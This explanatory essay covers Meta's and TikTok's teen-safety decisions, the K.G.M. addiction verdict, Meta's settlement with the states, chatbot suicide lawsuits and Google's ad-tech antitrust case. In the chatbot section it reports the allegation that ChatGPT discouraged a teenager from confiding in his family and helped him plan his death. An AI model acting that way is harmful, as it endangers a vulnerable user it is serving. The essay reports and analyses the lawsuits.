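TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the lawsuit took outdated documents out of context and picked misleading quotes. He also pointed out that TikTok had introduced the limit voluntarily. The public has mostly seen the state's summaries, so the full documents may contain better reasons. Nobody at TikTok seems to have publicly disputed the figures of 108.5 and 107.

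Meta's Take a Break tool reminds people to stop after 20 minutes. Its team wanted to test switching it on by default for new teenage users, but could not. Leaders called such a launch a "one-way door", because withdrawing a safety feature later would look bad. Staff had also agreed to reject any version that materially reduced growth, engagement or revenue.

Instagram launched the reminder tool switched off by default. Its staff had predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use it, and the districts put adoption at 0.45%. Instagram said publicly that more than 90% of the teenagers who set a reminder kept it. Both figures can be right, because out of 10,000 people, 45 would turn the reminder on and at least 41 of them would keep it.

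An earlier tool miscounted how long people had spent on the app. Staff considered withdrawing it in 2020 and worried about legal liability for the false numbers. They kept it, partly because they would otherwise lose credibility with mental health organizations.

Optional tools help the few people who want them, and adults may resent an app that interrupts them. But these tests are poor evidence that a milder remedy is enough. The tool TikTok tested reduced use by a minute and a half, and Meta never compared its tool with a stronger default.

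### Would users go somewhere worse?

Executives also compare their companies with competitors. In a Facebook post after Haugen's disclosures, Zuckerberg asked why Meta would employ more people to fight harmful content than any other company in its field if it did not care about the problem. He also told Congress that Meta's reports on harmful content were a model for others.

A reasonable argument behind this is that if Instagram alone became less absorbing, some teenagers might move to TikTok, where they were already spending nearly two hours a day, and their total time on feeds might not fall. One TikTok presentation described the competition as an "arms race for attention".

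But Meta's researchers did not find that its competitors were generally worse. According to one presentation, social comparison was worse on Instagram. Another document included a goal that Instagram stop being "uniquely worst" for teenagers' social comparison and body image.

Competitors had also tried a safer method of ranking. Instagram scores each post separately, so it can fill a page with dieting tips that are harmless one at a time. Listwise optimization scores a whole sequence of posts together and can lower the score if the sequence dwells on one subject. Meta staff knew that the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba and Kuaishou had used this method successfully. It may not have worked as well on Instagram, but their success weakens the claim that competition made safer ranking impossible.

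### Which losses companies accepted

| Change | Measured cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: fewer viral videos | 50 million hours a day | Accepted the loss |
| Facebook: ignore angry faces in ranking | None | Launched |
| Facebook: strongly demote posts "bad for the world" | Fewer sessions | Replaced with a weaker version |
| Facebook: demote more such posts, but weakly | None | Launched |
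| Instagram: hide others' like counts by default | 1.0% of revenue | Launched as an optional setting |
| TikTok: 60-minute limit for teenagers | 1.4% of teenagers' time | Launched |

Facebook's reduction in viral videos is the clearest case of a company accepting a substantial loss, although it hoped to gain comments in return. It shows that executives could override a measure of engagement when they thought another goal mattered more. The Instagram test is the clearest case of a company refusing to accept a loss, though both the loss and the benefit were uncertain.

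These cases probably make the companies look worse than a full list would, because leaks and lawsuits rarely reveal cases where managers quietly accepted a loss.

Small losses can also look large to the people who must approve them. One Meta employee celebrated because the ranking team had raised daily users by 0.1% every half-year. A product that costs 1% of revenue looks disastrous compared with gains of that size.

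Meta set similar limits on harm, allowing a change to its ranking algorithm to worsen a measure of safety by up to 0.1% for users in general and 0.24% for teenagers. If 20 changes in a row each did the maximum harm allowed, harm would rise by about 2% for users in general and 5% for teenagers. Meta's expert witness conceded that the teenagers' limit might plausibly be less protective than it should be. The company may have set it higher because results for a smaller group are noisier, but collecting more data would be a better way to deal with noise than loosening the limit.

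### What staff say about these decisions

Arturo Béjar worked on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. In 2023 he told a Senate committee that Meta exposed teenagers to bullying and material about self-harm. In August 2026 he testified for a group of states suing Meta (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2021 that it was "just not true" that Meta put profit before safety. Béjar called that inaccurate and said that at almost every turn the company had chosen more users and revenue.

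Béjar also called Meta's safety features "designed to fail", comparing an optional setting to an air bag that drivers must switch on before every trip. The low use of Take a Break supports the comparison, though it doesn't prove that anyone intended the tool to fail. When Meta's lawyer asked whether he had solved any of the problems, Béjar said that nobody had, and that the teams were full of qualified people. His answer helps Meta somewhat, because it suggests that the problems were hard as well as unprofitable to solve.

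Other former staff describe the same pressure. One researcher testified that colleagues laughed at a proposal to return to a newest-first feed, saying it would lower engagement. A member of Facebook's Responsible AI team said the company had disbanded the team.

Some messages suggest that managers avoided bad news rather than weighing it. One Instagram employee wrote that "IG is a drug" and that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, "freaked out" when the employee mentioned dopamine in a review. Mosseri later told Congress that he did not believe the research suggested Meta's products were addictive. He may have been sincere, but if the employee's account is accurate, he had also made that research unpleasant to bring up.

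Gregor Hochmuth, an engineer who left Instagram in 2014, told Roose and colleagues that people who take home a giant paycheck have to tell themselves it is for a good cause. His explanation is close to the laboratory findings on belief, but Facebook's own staff survey partly contradicts it. The share of staff who thought the company had a positive impact on the world fell from about three quarters to about half during 2020, although its salaries were still among the highest in the industry.

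Interviews with staff whose job is to raise ethical problems help explain why doubts so often had little effect. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd found in 2019 that these staff had to work within three assumptions their companies already held: that talented engineers can judge what is right, that technology can fix the problems it causes, and that ethics must suit the market. Someone who accepts all three will tend to propose adding a new setting and will rarely propose scaling back the product.

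In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues reported that these employees struggled for attention in companies organized around product launches. Ethical harm was hard to quantify, while managers had numerical targets for almost everything else. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships the employees relied on, and people who raised problems took a personal risk. The "bad for the world" team had found a way to measure harm, but the company still put a different metric first.

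Letting users take part in design might give their interests more weight. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about public participation in AI, nine of them staff at companies that develop it. The interviewees supported participation in principle but described it as expensive and scattered across teams, and said companies had no incentive to be open about it. Members of the public who took part got no power to make decisions. The researchers found many of the interviewees through their own contacts, so a wider sample might have been less sympathetic to participation. Three of the 12 would not let the researchers quote them.

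## Court cases over feeds and chatbots

Lawsuits revealed many of the internal tests at Meta and TikTok. In their defence, the companies mainly argued that the law shields them from claims over other people's posts, that the Constitution protects their feeds as speech, that nobody had proved the feeds caused harm, and that some internal papers were confidential legal advice. In early 2026 a jury considered a claim of social media addiction for the first time.

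### A lawsuit about design

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her anxiety and depression. Her case was a bellwether, a case tried early to show how thousands of similar claims might turn out. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, were also defendants but settled for undisclosed sums before the trial.

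Her lawyers borrowed their theory from suits over dangerous products, in which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design. They blamed infinite scroll and autoplay rather than any particular post. Infinite scroll gives a feed no end, and autoplay starts the next video without waiting for the user. The formal claims were negligence and failure to warn.

### Other people's content

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. Meta argued that Section 230 also barred K.G.M.'s claims, because infinite scroll had only led her to watch what other people posted.

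The Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) rejected this argument and sent the case to a jury. Judge Carolyn Kuhl wrote that a feature impelling someone to keep watching can itself cause harm. A company doesn't gain immunity just because the harm wouldn't have happened without somebody's content.

Suppose a girl loses sleep because cooking videos keep starting by themselves. A court can blame autoplay without judging any of the videos. If she instead develops an eating disorder after watching hundreds of videos about dieting, the court will have a much harder time separating the videos from the software that chose them.

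After the verdict, Meta told Kuhl that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This objection has some force even in the first example, since nobody would scroll endlessly through blank pages. But harm can have two causes, and California law requires only that the design be a substantial factor in causing it.

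Ranking posts is closer to publishing than infinite scroll is, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether platforms can be sued over it. In 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok over a video it had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died after copying a dangerous challenge. The judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit threw out a suit that blamed Facebook's algorithm for helping to radicalize a mass murderer, because the court considered arranging posts part of publishing them.

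Kuhl had already ruled in 2024 that Section 230 protects some features. When Google asked her to decide separately whether YouTube's curated feeds could count against the company, she refused on procedural grounds, which left the disagreement unresolved. The case therefore threatens infinite scroll and autoplay more clearly than it threatens the ranking formula.

### Feeds as speech

Meta also argued that the claims violated the First Amendment because they targeted its "choices about how to organize and present third-party speech". It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Meta and Google. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It did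 not decide whether a platform also expresses itself through a feed that responds only to how users behave.

That exception could be large. X's feed ranks posts mainly by predicting what each user will do, although people at X choose the weights. Kuhl held that endless scrolling is unlike an editor's choice because it affects users in the same way whatever the posts contain, so she didn't need to decide how expressive a ranking formula like X's is.

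NetChoice has also sued to block state laws on feeds before they take effect. A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block most of the law, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. It did block a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own suits. To win by arguing that its feed is expressive, a company may have to show a court how its algorithm works, which many companies would rather keep secret.

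The first two defences are also hard to combine. To claim immunity under Section 230, a company emphasizes that the posts belong to other people, but to claim First Amendment protection, it emphasizes that the arrangement is its own. Both can be true, since an editor who prints readers' letters still chooses which ones to print. But the Third Circuit treated the arrangement as the company's own speech and denied it immunity for that reason, so a company that proves its ranking is speech may lose its immunity for harm the ranking causes.

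### Proof of harm

Meta responded publicly to the verdict by calling teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and arguing that nobody can link it to any one app. Before the trial, Kuhl had agreed with Google that the questions of causation were "undeniably complex", but she thought this was a reason to let a jury decide them.

The companies first tried to keep jurors from hearing most of the plaintiffs' expert testimony. Kuhl rejected that attempt in September 2025 (Clough, 2025, *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm*). One of the experts, Bagot, concluded that features such as autoplay could cause the kinds of harm K.G.M. described. K.G.M. testified that autoplay had contributed to her addiction.

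For the claim about warnings, K.G.M.'s lawyers relied on her mother, who had learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter started using the apps. The mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known. Meta argued that a warning in Instagram's terms of service would have made no difference because K.G.M. hadn't read them. The plaintiff's expert on warnings had a larger and more prominent warning in mind.

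A jury in such a case decides whether the design probably harmed one person, while researchers measure the average effect on thousands of users. That average may be close to zero even if a few people are badly harmed, so the small effects in experiments on quitting Facebook neither refute nor support K.G.M.'s claim. Her testimony is weak scientific evidence, because she can't know how her adolescence would have gone without Instagram, and she stood to gain from the answer she gave. The best evidence would have been large experiments on teenagers, which the companies were better placed to run than anyone else.

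### What lawyers told the researchers

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its requests for legal advice, and the answers, out of discovery, but it does not cover the underlying facts. If a study finds that a feed makes teenagers sleep less, sending the results to a lawyer does not make them privileged, though a discussion with the lawyer about whether to publish them usually is privileged.

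Attorney-client privilege does not apply when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court applied that exception to Meta. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to remove or limit parts of their research on harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta replied that these were routine discussions with lawyers and that nobody had deleted any findings.

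In August 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who hears the suits by states and school districts, raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* mentions these concerns without giving details.

A lawyer's advice against a study is poor evidence that managers expected bad results, since a cautious lawyer might give the same advice about a safe product. The advice may explain why the record has gaps, because staff who learn that research creates legal risk will propose less of it.

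### The verdict and the appeals

The trial lasted five weeks, and both Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and Google for 30%.

The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on compensation, the Daily Journal reported. California requires at least nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case, so one more dissenter on compensation would have prevented the award.

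Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June in a ruling that repeated her earlier answers on Section 230 and free speech. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared."

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July. Both companies left their arguments for later filings. YouTube has a further defence that Meta lacks, which is that a service for sharing and streaming videos is not social media. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes this as one of YouTube's core arguments at trial.

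An appeal makes sense for Meta even though its share of the damages is only $4.2 million. A thousand similar verdicts would cost it $4.2 billion, and an appeal court could end most of the cases at once by reading Section 230 more broadly. A California appeal court's decision, unlike Kuhl's ruling, would bind trial courts throughout the state.

During the appeal, Meta avoided other trials by settling. In May it settled a school district's suit that was about to be the first of its kind to reach a jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). On 30 October it settled the second Los Angeles case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

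### New Mexico and the price of a violation

State governments can avoid Section 230 by accusing a company of deceiving consumers, because the law covers content provided by others and not the company's statements about its own safety.

New Mexico won such a case on 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict. After less than a day of deliberation, a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* reports that the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total, which implies 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal. The state also wanted a judge to order Meta to check users' ages and stop minors from sending encrypted messages, and the court scheduled a separate trial on those demands for May.

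In September another New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*).

When a law sets a penalty for each violation, the total can be almost any amount, because the law often leaves room to argue about what counts as a violation. A false statement could count once, or once for every teenager who saw it. In the states' federal case, which went to trial in Oakland in August 2026, the two sides' estimates were very far apart. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL* reports that Gonzalez Rogers called the states' $1.4 trillion "unreasonable" and said Meta's $4 million was "not even a slap on the hand." The larger figure comes from a filing by Meta about what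 it might have to pay, and the Associated Press noted that the states had not officially named a sum. At New Mexico's rate of $5,000 per violation, $4 million would cover 800 violations and $1.4 trillion would cover 280 million.

The table compares these sums with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

| | Amount | Time in which Meta takes in as much |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's estimate of the states' penalty | $4 million | 10 minutes |
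| Meta's share of the Los Angeles verdict | $4.2 million | 11 minutes |
| First New Mexico verdict | $375 million | 16 hours |
| Settlement with the states, guaranteed part | $12.1 billion | 22 days |
| Settlement with the states, maximum | $17.1 billion | 31 days |
| Highest estimate of the states' penalty | $1.4 trillion | 7 years |

### The settlement with the states

Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court, accusing it of addicting children by design, hiding the harm, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first. On 26 August, in the second week of the trial, Meta settled with them and with most other states. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day.

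Reported totals for Meta's agreement differ in what they include. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) splits that figure into at least $12.1 billion over ten years and a further $5 billion that depends on other companies. Meta's own total of about $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas for up to $1 billion, which Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) also describes. New Mexico is not on Meta's list of participating states.

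Meta (2026) set out the main changes, which apply to users under 18 in the participating states:

- Teenagers get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and need a parent's permission to turn it off.
- The apps block them from midnight to 6 a.m. and mute most notifications during school hours. Direct messages are exempt from these limits.
- Instagram and Facebook hide the number of likes by default.
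- Teenagers can choose a feed that recommendation systems do not personalize, and can turn off autoplay. Parents can make either setting compulsory.

Meta must also get better at identifying children who lie about their age. An independent auditor will check its compliance every year for five years, with access to staff, data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but other recommendations are not binding. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, who welcomed the audits but expected that the states would have to keep the reports confidential. In that case, the public would still depend on leaks and lawsuits to learn what the auditor found.

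The settlement does not change infinite scroll, which was central to the case Meta lost five months earlier. Personalized ranking also remains the default. Fewer than one teenager in 200 turned on Instagram's reminder to take a break, so probably few will choose the other feed unprompted, though Meta has agreed to remind them of it and some parents will insist on it.

The time limit is stronger than the one TikTok tested, because a teenager can't dismiss it alone. But the teenagers in TikTok's test averaged 108.5 minutes a day on that app, already less than two hours. If use of Meta's apps is similar, the limit will mainly affect the heaviest users, who may need it most.

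In the settlement, Meta agreed to hidden like counts, which had cost Instagram about 1% of revenue when it tested them on users in general. The Ninth Circuit had blocked California's law from requiring them, on free-speech grounds. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking a court to approve such terms, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design. That goes too far, since a party can give up a right in a settlement without conceding that it never had it. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, makes the more modest point that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted.

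Spread over ten years, the guaranteed $12.1 billion is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. Meta expected to record a charge of only about $10 billion for the whole agreement, probably because money paid later is worth less. With Texas included, the guaranteed amount is $12.7 billion, which would be worth about $9.8 billion today if paid in ten equal annual installments, assuming 5% interest.

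### Why $5 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube

Meta will owe the rest of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. Half of it depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. If they agree, Meta's rules also become stricter. Its daily limit falls to one hour per app, the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both last for ten years instead of five.

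Meta promised to pay more and restrict itself further if its competitors give in. It says teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another", so a rule for one company protects nobody. Meta also has a financial reason to want the limits to cover its rivals, which would otherwise gain the time teenagers could no longer spend on its apps. A one-hour limit across the industry could cost Meta less than a two-hour limit that applied to Meta alone.

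The condition also gives the states an incentive to pursue Meta's competitors, in effect a reward of about $5 billion from Meta. A state that pressures TikTok and YouTube into a deal collects from them and then from Meta as well. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's attempt to shift the whole industry might work, but its attempt to "stop the bleeding" from other lawsuits would not. The settlement does not resolve claims by individuals and school districts.

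The condition may be good for teenagers if they do move between apps, so it is hard to tell from this clause whether Meta cares about the problem or only about its market share. Either concern would lead it to ask for the same thing.

### Chatbots

Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbot companies because their own software writes the words that users complain about. These companies have relied more on other arguments.

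Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the technology. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. It relied on the public's First Amendment right to receive speech, which doesn't depend on a chatbot having rights, and on earlier rulings that threw out suits blaming films and games for suicides.

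In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and she allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states, so no appeal court ruled on the free-speech defence in her case.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They said that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI mainly disputed that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had misused it. The company said that Raine had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.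 It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users to get around safety measures. OpenAI also invoked Section 230. Seven more suits against the company followed that month, four of them over suicides.

The 100 warnings support OpenAI's case on causation, since they show that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Raine to help. But his parents can also use them to argue that software able to recognize the danger 100 times should have ended the conversation. OpenAI's argument based on its terms of use looks weaker, because manufacturers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a company whose product is popular with teenagers can foresee that some of them will ignore its rules.

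Character.AI and OpenAI also earn most of their income from these chatbots, but a lawsuit over one death rarely threatens the whole product. The companies can add parental controls or restrict minors' use and keep their adult customers, so they have less reason to fight a suit to the end than their dependence on the chatbots might suggest.

### Motive in the courtroom

Nearly every company that faces a large claim contests it, so Meta and Google's defense in court is very weak evidence of what their managers believed. Google's spokesman was right to call its challenges to the Los Angeles verdict "standard motions".

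The exhibits are more informative, but opponents chose the most damaging ones. A trial partly corrects this bias, because the defendant can show the jury other documents and question the plaintiff's witnesses. Summaries of evidence in a complaint or a press release have not been tested this way.

The jury's finding of malice is the closest these cases come to an official finding about motive. In California, malice includes willfully and knowingly disregarding other people's safety, even without a wish to hurt anyone, and it must be proved by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who sincerely believed that Instagram was harmless would not meet that definition, so the jury must have concluded that at least some people in charge knew it wasn't. Kuhl upheld the finding. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) quotes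 her as seeing substantial evidence that YouTube had put its profits ahead of the safety of minors. At that stage, though, a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, not whether it was correct.

The theory of revenue dependence poorly explains which companies fought and which settled. TikTok and Snap also get most of their revenue from advertising, yet both settled before the Los Angeles trial. Google fought, although YouTube's advertising brings in only about a tenth of Alphabet's revenue. TikTok and Snap may have settled because they had less money for a long fight, or because their lawyers thought the evidence against them was worse. Meta fought in March but settled in May, August and October. Its dependence on advertising had not changed, but by then two juries had shown that it could lose.

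Settling before or during a trial also keeps evidence from coming out. When Meta reached its agreement with the states, Mosseri had just begun to testify in Oakland, and the jury had not yet heard from Zuckerberg.

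## The antitrust case over Google's ad technology

Unlike Meta, which settled many of its cases before a verdict, Google fought its ad technology case to a ruling. It lost, but has so far kept the whole business. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued in January 2023, accusing Google of monopolizing the software that places ads on other companies' websites. These ads bring in at most 7% of Alphabet's revenue, and Google passes most of that money on to the websites' publishers.

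### The server, the exchange and the buying tools

When someone opens a newspaper's web page, three kinds of software help fill the ad space. The newspaper's ad server decides which ad goes into each slot. Advertisers' buying tools decide how much to bid. An exchange connects the two by collecting bids and running an auction.

Google owns a leading product of each kind. Its ad server is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP) and its exchange is AdX. Small advertisers mostly buy through Google Ads, formerly AdWords, and large ones through Display & Video 360 (DV360). Google can therefore represent both the seller and the buyer and run the auction between them. AdX usually keeps 20% of what the advertiser pays.

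### Three rules that favoured AdX

Under the first rule, known as First Look, DFP offered each slot to AdX before any other exchange. AdX could take it by beating the average price the others had paid. Suppose a rival exchange has paid an average of $2 per thousand views. If AdX's best bidder offers $2.10, AdX gets the slot, even if a buyer on the rival exchange would pay $3 to reach that reader. Google could fairly reply that a live bid from AdX was an improvement on the earlier practice, in which publishers offered space to one exchange after another at preset prices.

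In about 2014, publishers found a way around First Look called header bidding, in which code in the web page asked several exchanges for bids before it contacted the ad server. The publisher then gave DFP the best of these bids, and DFP used it as the minimum price in AdX's auction. Under this arrangement, known as Last Look, AdX's bidders only had to beat a price that the other exchanges could no longer change.

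Suppose an airline would pay up to $6 per thousand views and a car maker up to $5. The airline bids $4 through a rival exchange, hoping for a bargain, and the car maker uses AdX. Leaving out fees, the result depends on the rules:

| Rules | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One sealed bid each, and the car maker offers $3.80 | Airline | $4.00 |
| One sealed bid each, and the car maker offers $4.40 | Car maker | $4.40 |
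| AdX has Last Look | Car maker | $4.01 |
| Both can keep raising their bids | Airline | $5.01 |

With Last Look, the car maker wins for a cent more than the airline's bid, without guessing that bid. The publisher gets a dollar less than in an open contest, and the space goes to the advertiser who values it less. The airline could have guaranteed a win by bidding more than $5, but would then have paid its full bid. Advertisers therefore had a reason to move to AdX, which collected a fee on every sale it won.

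Google argued that nobody had designed Last Look, and that it arose because publishers chose to enter header bids into DFP as minimum prices. Google dropped the feature in 2019, when it changed AdX's auction so that winners paid what they bid. That year it also introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

Some publishers had set higher minimum prices for AdX to keep its rivals in business. If a publisher's minimum was $4 for AdX and $3 for everyone else, a rival's bid of $3.20 beat an AdX bid of $3.50. The publisher earned 30 cents less for that slot, but it supported an alternative to Google and gave AdX's bidders a reason to offer more next time. With a single minimum of $3, AdX would have won. Google said the rules made auctions simpler and fairer to buyers, who had faced different minimums for the same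 space.

### The ruling of April 2025

In 2024, Google avoided a jury trial by paying the full damages the government had claimed for federal agencies that bought advertisements, about $2.3 million. This left only questions that a judge could decide alone. Judge Leonie Brinkema heard the case in Alexandria, Virginia, and ruled on 17 April 2025.

Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges for open-web display advertising. These are ads on ordinary websites rather than in apps, social networks or search results. Google's ad server, DFP, had about 90% of its market. Its exchange, AdX, had kept its 20% fee for years although rivals charged less, which Brinkema took as direct evidence of monopoly power.

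She also found that Google had illegally tied the two products together by requiring publishers to use DFP to receive AdX's live bids. Google Ads brought in a huge number of small advertisers, and publishers could reach most of them only through AdX. A newspaper that earned 40% of its advertising income from those buyers could not switch to a better ad server without putting that income at risk. Brinkema concluded that Google had further strengthened its position by imposing anticompetitive policies on its own customers, including the 2019 pricing rules.

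The government lost its claim of a third monopoly, in the networks advertisers use to buy ads, because Brinkema held that it had not proved such a market existed. She also rejected the claim that Google had broken the law by buying DoubleClick in 2008 and Admeld, another ad tech company, in 2011. Google said it had won half the case and would appeal the other half.

### What staff wrote and what they deleted

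Messages in evidence show that some employees saw the conflict of interest. In 2016 Jonathan Bellack, a product manager, asked colleagues whether there was a deeper problem with Google owning the platform, the exchange and a huge ad network. He compared the arrangement to Goldman Sachs or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange. Another manager, Chris LaSala, doubted that comparing two bids was worth 20% of the price. David Rosenblatt, who had run DoubleClick before joining Google, said it took an act of God to make a publisher change ad servers.

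These messages are good evidence that managers knew how much power they had over publishers, but weaker evidence that anyone thought the conduct was illegal. Bellack was asking a question, and a manager could think the fee too high while sincerely believing that a combined system worked better than separate ones. LaSala's doubt does suggest that Google made a calculated decision to keep the fee at 20% because it could.

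The record has gaps because Google let internal chats disappear after 24 hours unless a participant turned history on. For years it left that choice to employees, even those under instructions to preserve evidence. Staff also marked messages as privileged, or copied in a lawyer, when they weren't seeking legal advice. Brinkema wrote that Google's disregard for evidence preservation rules and its misuse of privilege might well deserve sanctions. She imposed none because the surviving evidence was enough to decide the case.

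Many companies delete chats automatically, and most of the lost messages were probably trivial. But routine deletion also destroys any messages that might have shown managers were acting in good faith. A judge who had found the remaining evidence inconclusive could have assumed that the missing chats were damaging. Google therefore took a legal risk, and outsiders can't tell whether the deletions helped it.

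### Google's defences

Google argued first that the government had defined the market too narrowly. Advertisers can move their money from news sites to Instagram, TikTok or streaming television, so Google said the court should consider a single broad market for matching ad buyers with sellers, in which it faced strong competitors. The government replied that publishers couldn't switch in the same way, because a newspaper can't use Instagram's software to sell space on its own website. Brinkema accepted the government's markets for the server and the exchange but rejected its alleged market in advertiser networks.

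Google also relied on the principle that a company needn't help its rivals. Brinkema answered that the case was largely about restrictions on Google's own customers, the publishers.

Another argument was that the tools are simple and cheap, and that a breakup would hurt small businesses and small publishers most. This has some merit, since a bakery can advertise on thousands of websites through Google Ads without hiring anyone. But the government was asking Google to sell AdX, not Google Ads. The bakery could have kept using Google Ads after the sale, though it might have faced some disruption during the transition.

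The argument about technical difficulty mattered most after Google had lost. The government wanted Google to sell AdX within a year of the final judgment and publish the code DFP uses to make its final choice of advertisement. If competition didn't recover, Google would have to sell the rest of DFP too. A software expert estimated that publishing the code would take 24 months and that tools for moving publishers' data would take 18 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*).

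In its post-trial brief, Google pointed out that the government's main technical expert had admitted that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. The same would be true of almost any outside expert on a large private system. If courts treat this as a reason to prefer the owner's account of what is feasible, the owner has an advantage whether or not that account is right. The government could have narrowed the gap in knowledge by hiring former Google engineers, but they would not have known the current code.

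Google's own conduct suggests that a sale was possible. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Google had offered to sell AdX to end the European Commission's investigation, and that European publishers had rejected the offer as too little. The offer makes it harder to believe that Google's managers thought a sale was unworkable. But an offer made in private talks doesn't prove that a sale would have been easy, and Google may have had a slower or narrower one in mind.

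In its May 2025 filing, Google (2025) proposed changes to its conduct instead of a sale. It offered to make AdX's live bids available to rival ad servers, withdraw the Unified Pricing Rules, and promise not to rebuild First Look or Last Look. A trustee would monitor compliance for three years.

The government replied that Google would find new ways to favour itself. Matthew Huppert, a government lawyer, told the court that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way," The Current reported. The government wanted rules against subtle methods such as slowing down rivals' bids, limiting their number or changing the information that came with them. Google's past conduct gave some support to this argument, since it had introduced the Unified Pricing Rules in the same year that it gave up Last Look.

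### No sale

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals in a two-page order and accepted most of the proposed behavioral remedies, with her own changes. The court released her reasons two weeks later. She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed," according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) gives a detailed but critical account of the opinion. Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex and take too much work, and that sharing data and connecting Google's tools with rivals' would achieve the same purpose. She agreed with Google that courts don't normally order sales in cases about tying. The government had not secured a buyer for AdX. Interested companies testified that they couldn't commit to buying it before examining it, which is normal for a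 large acquisition.

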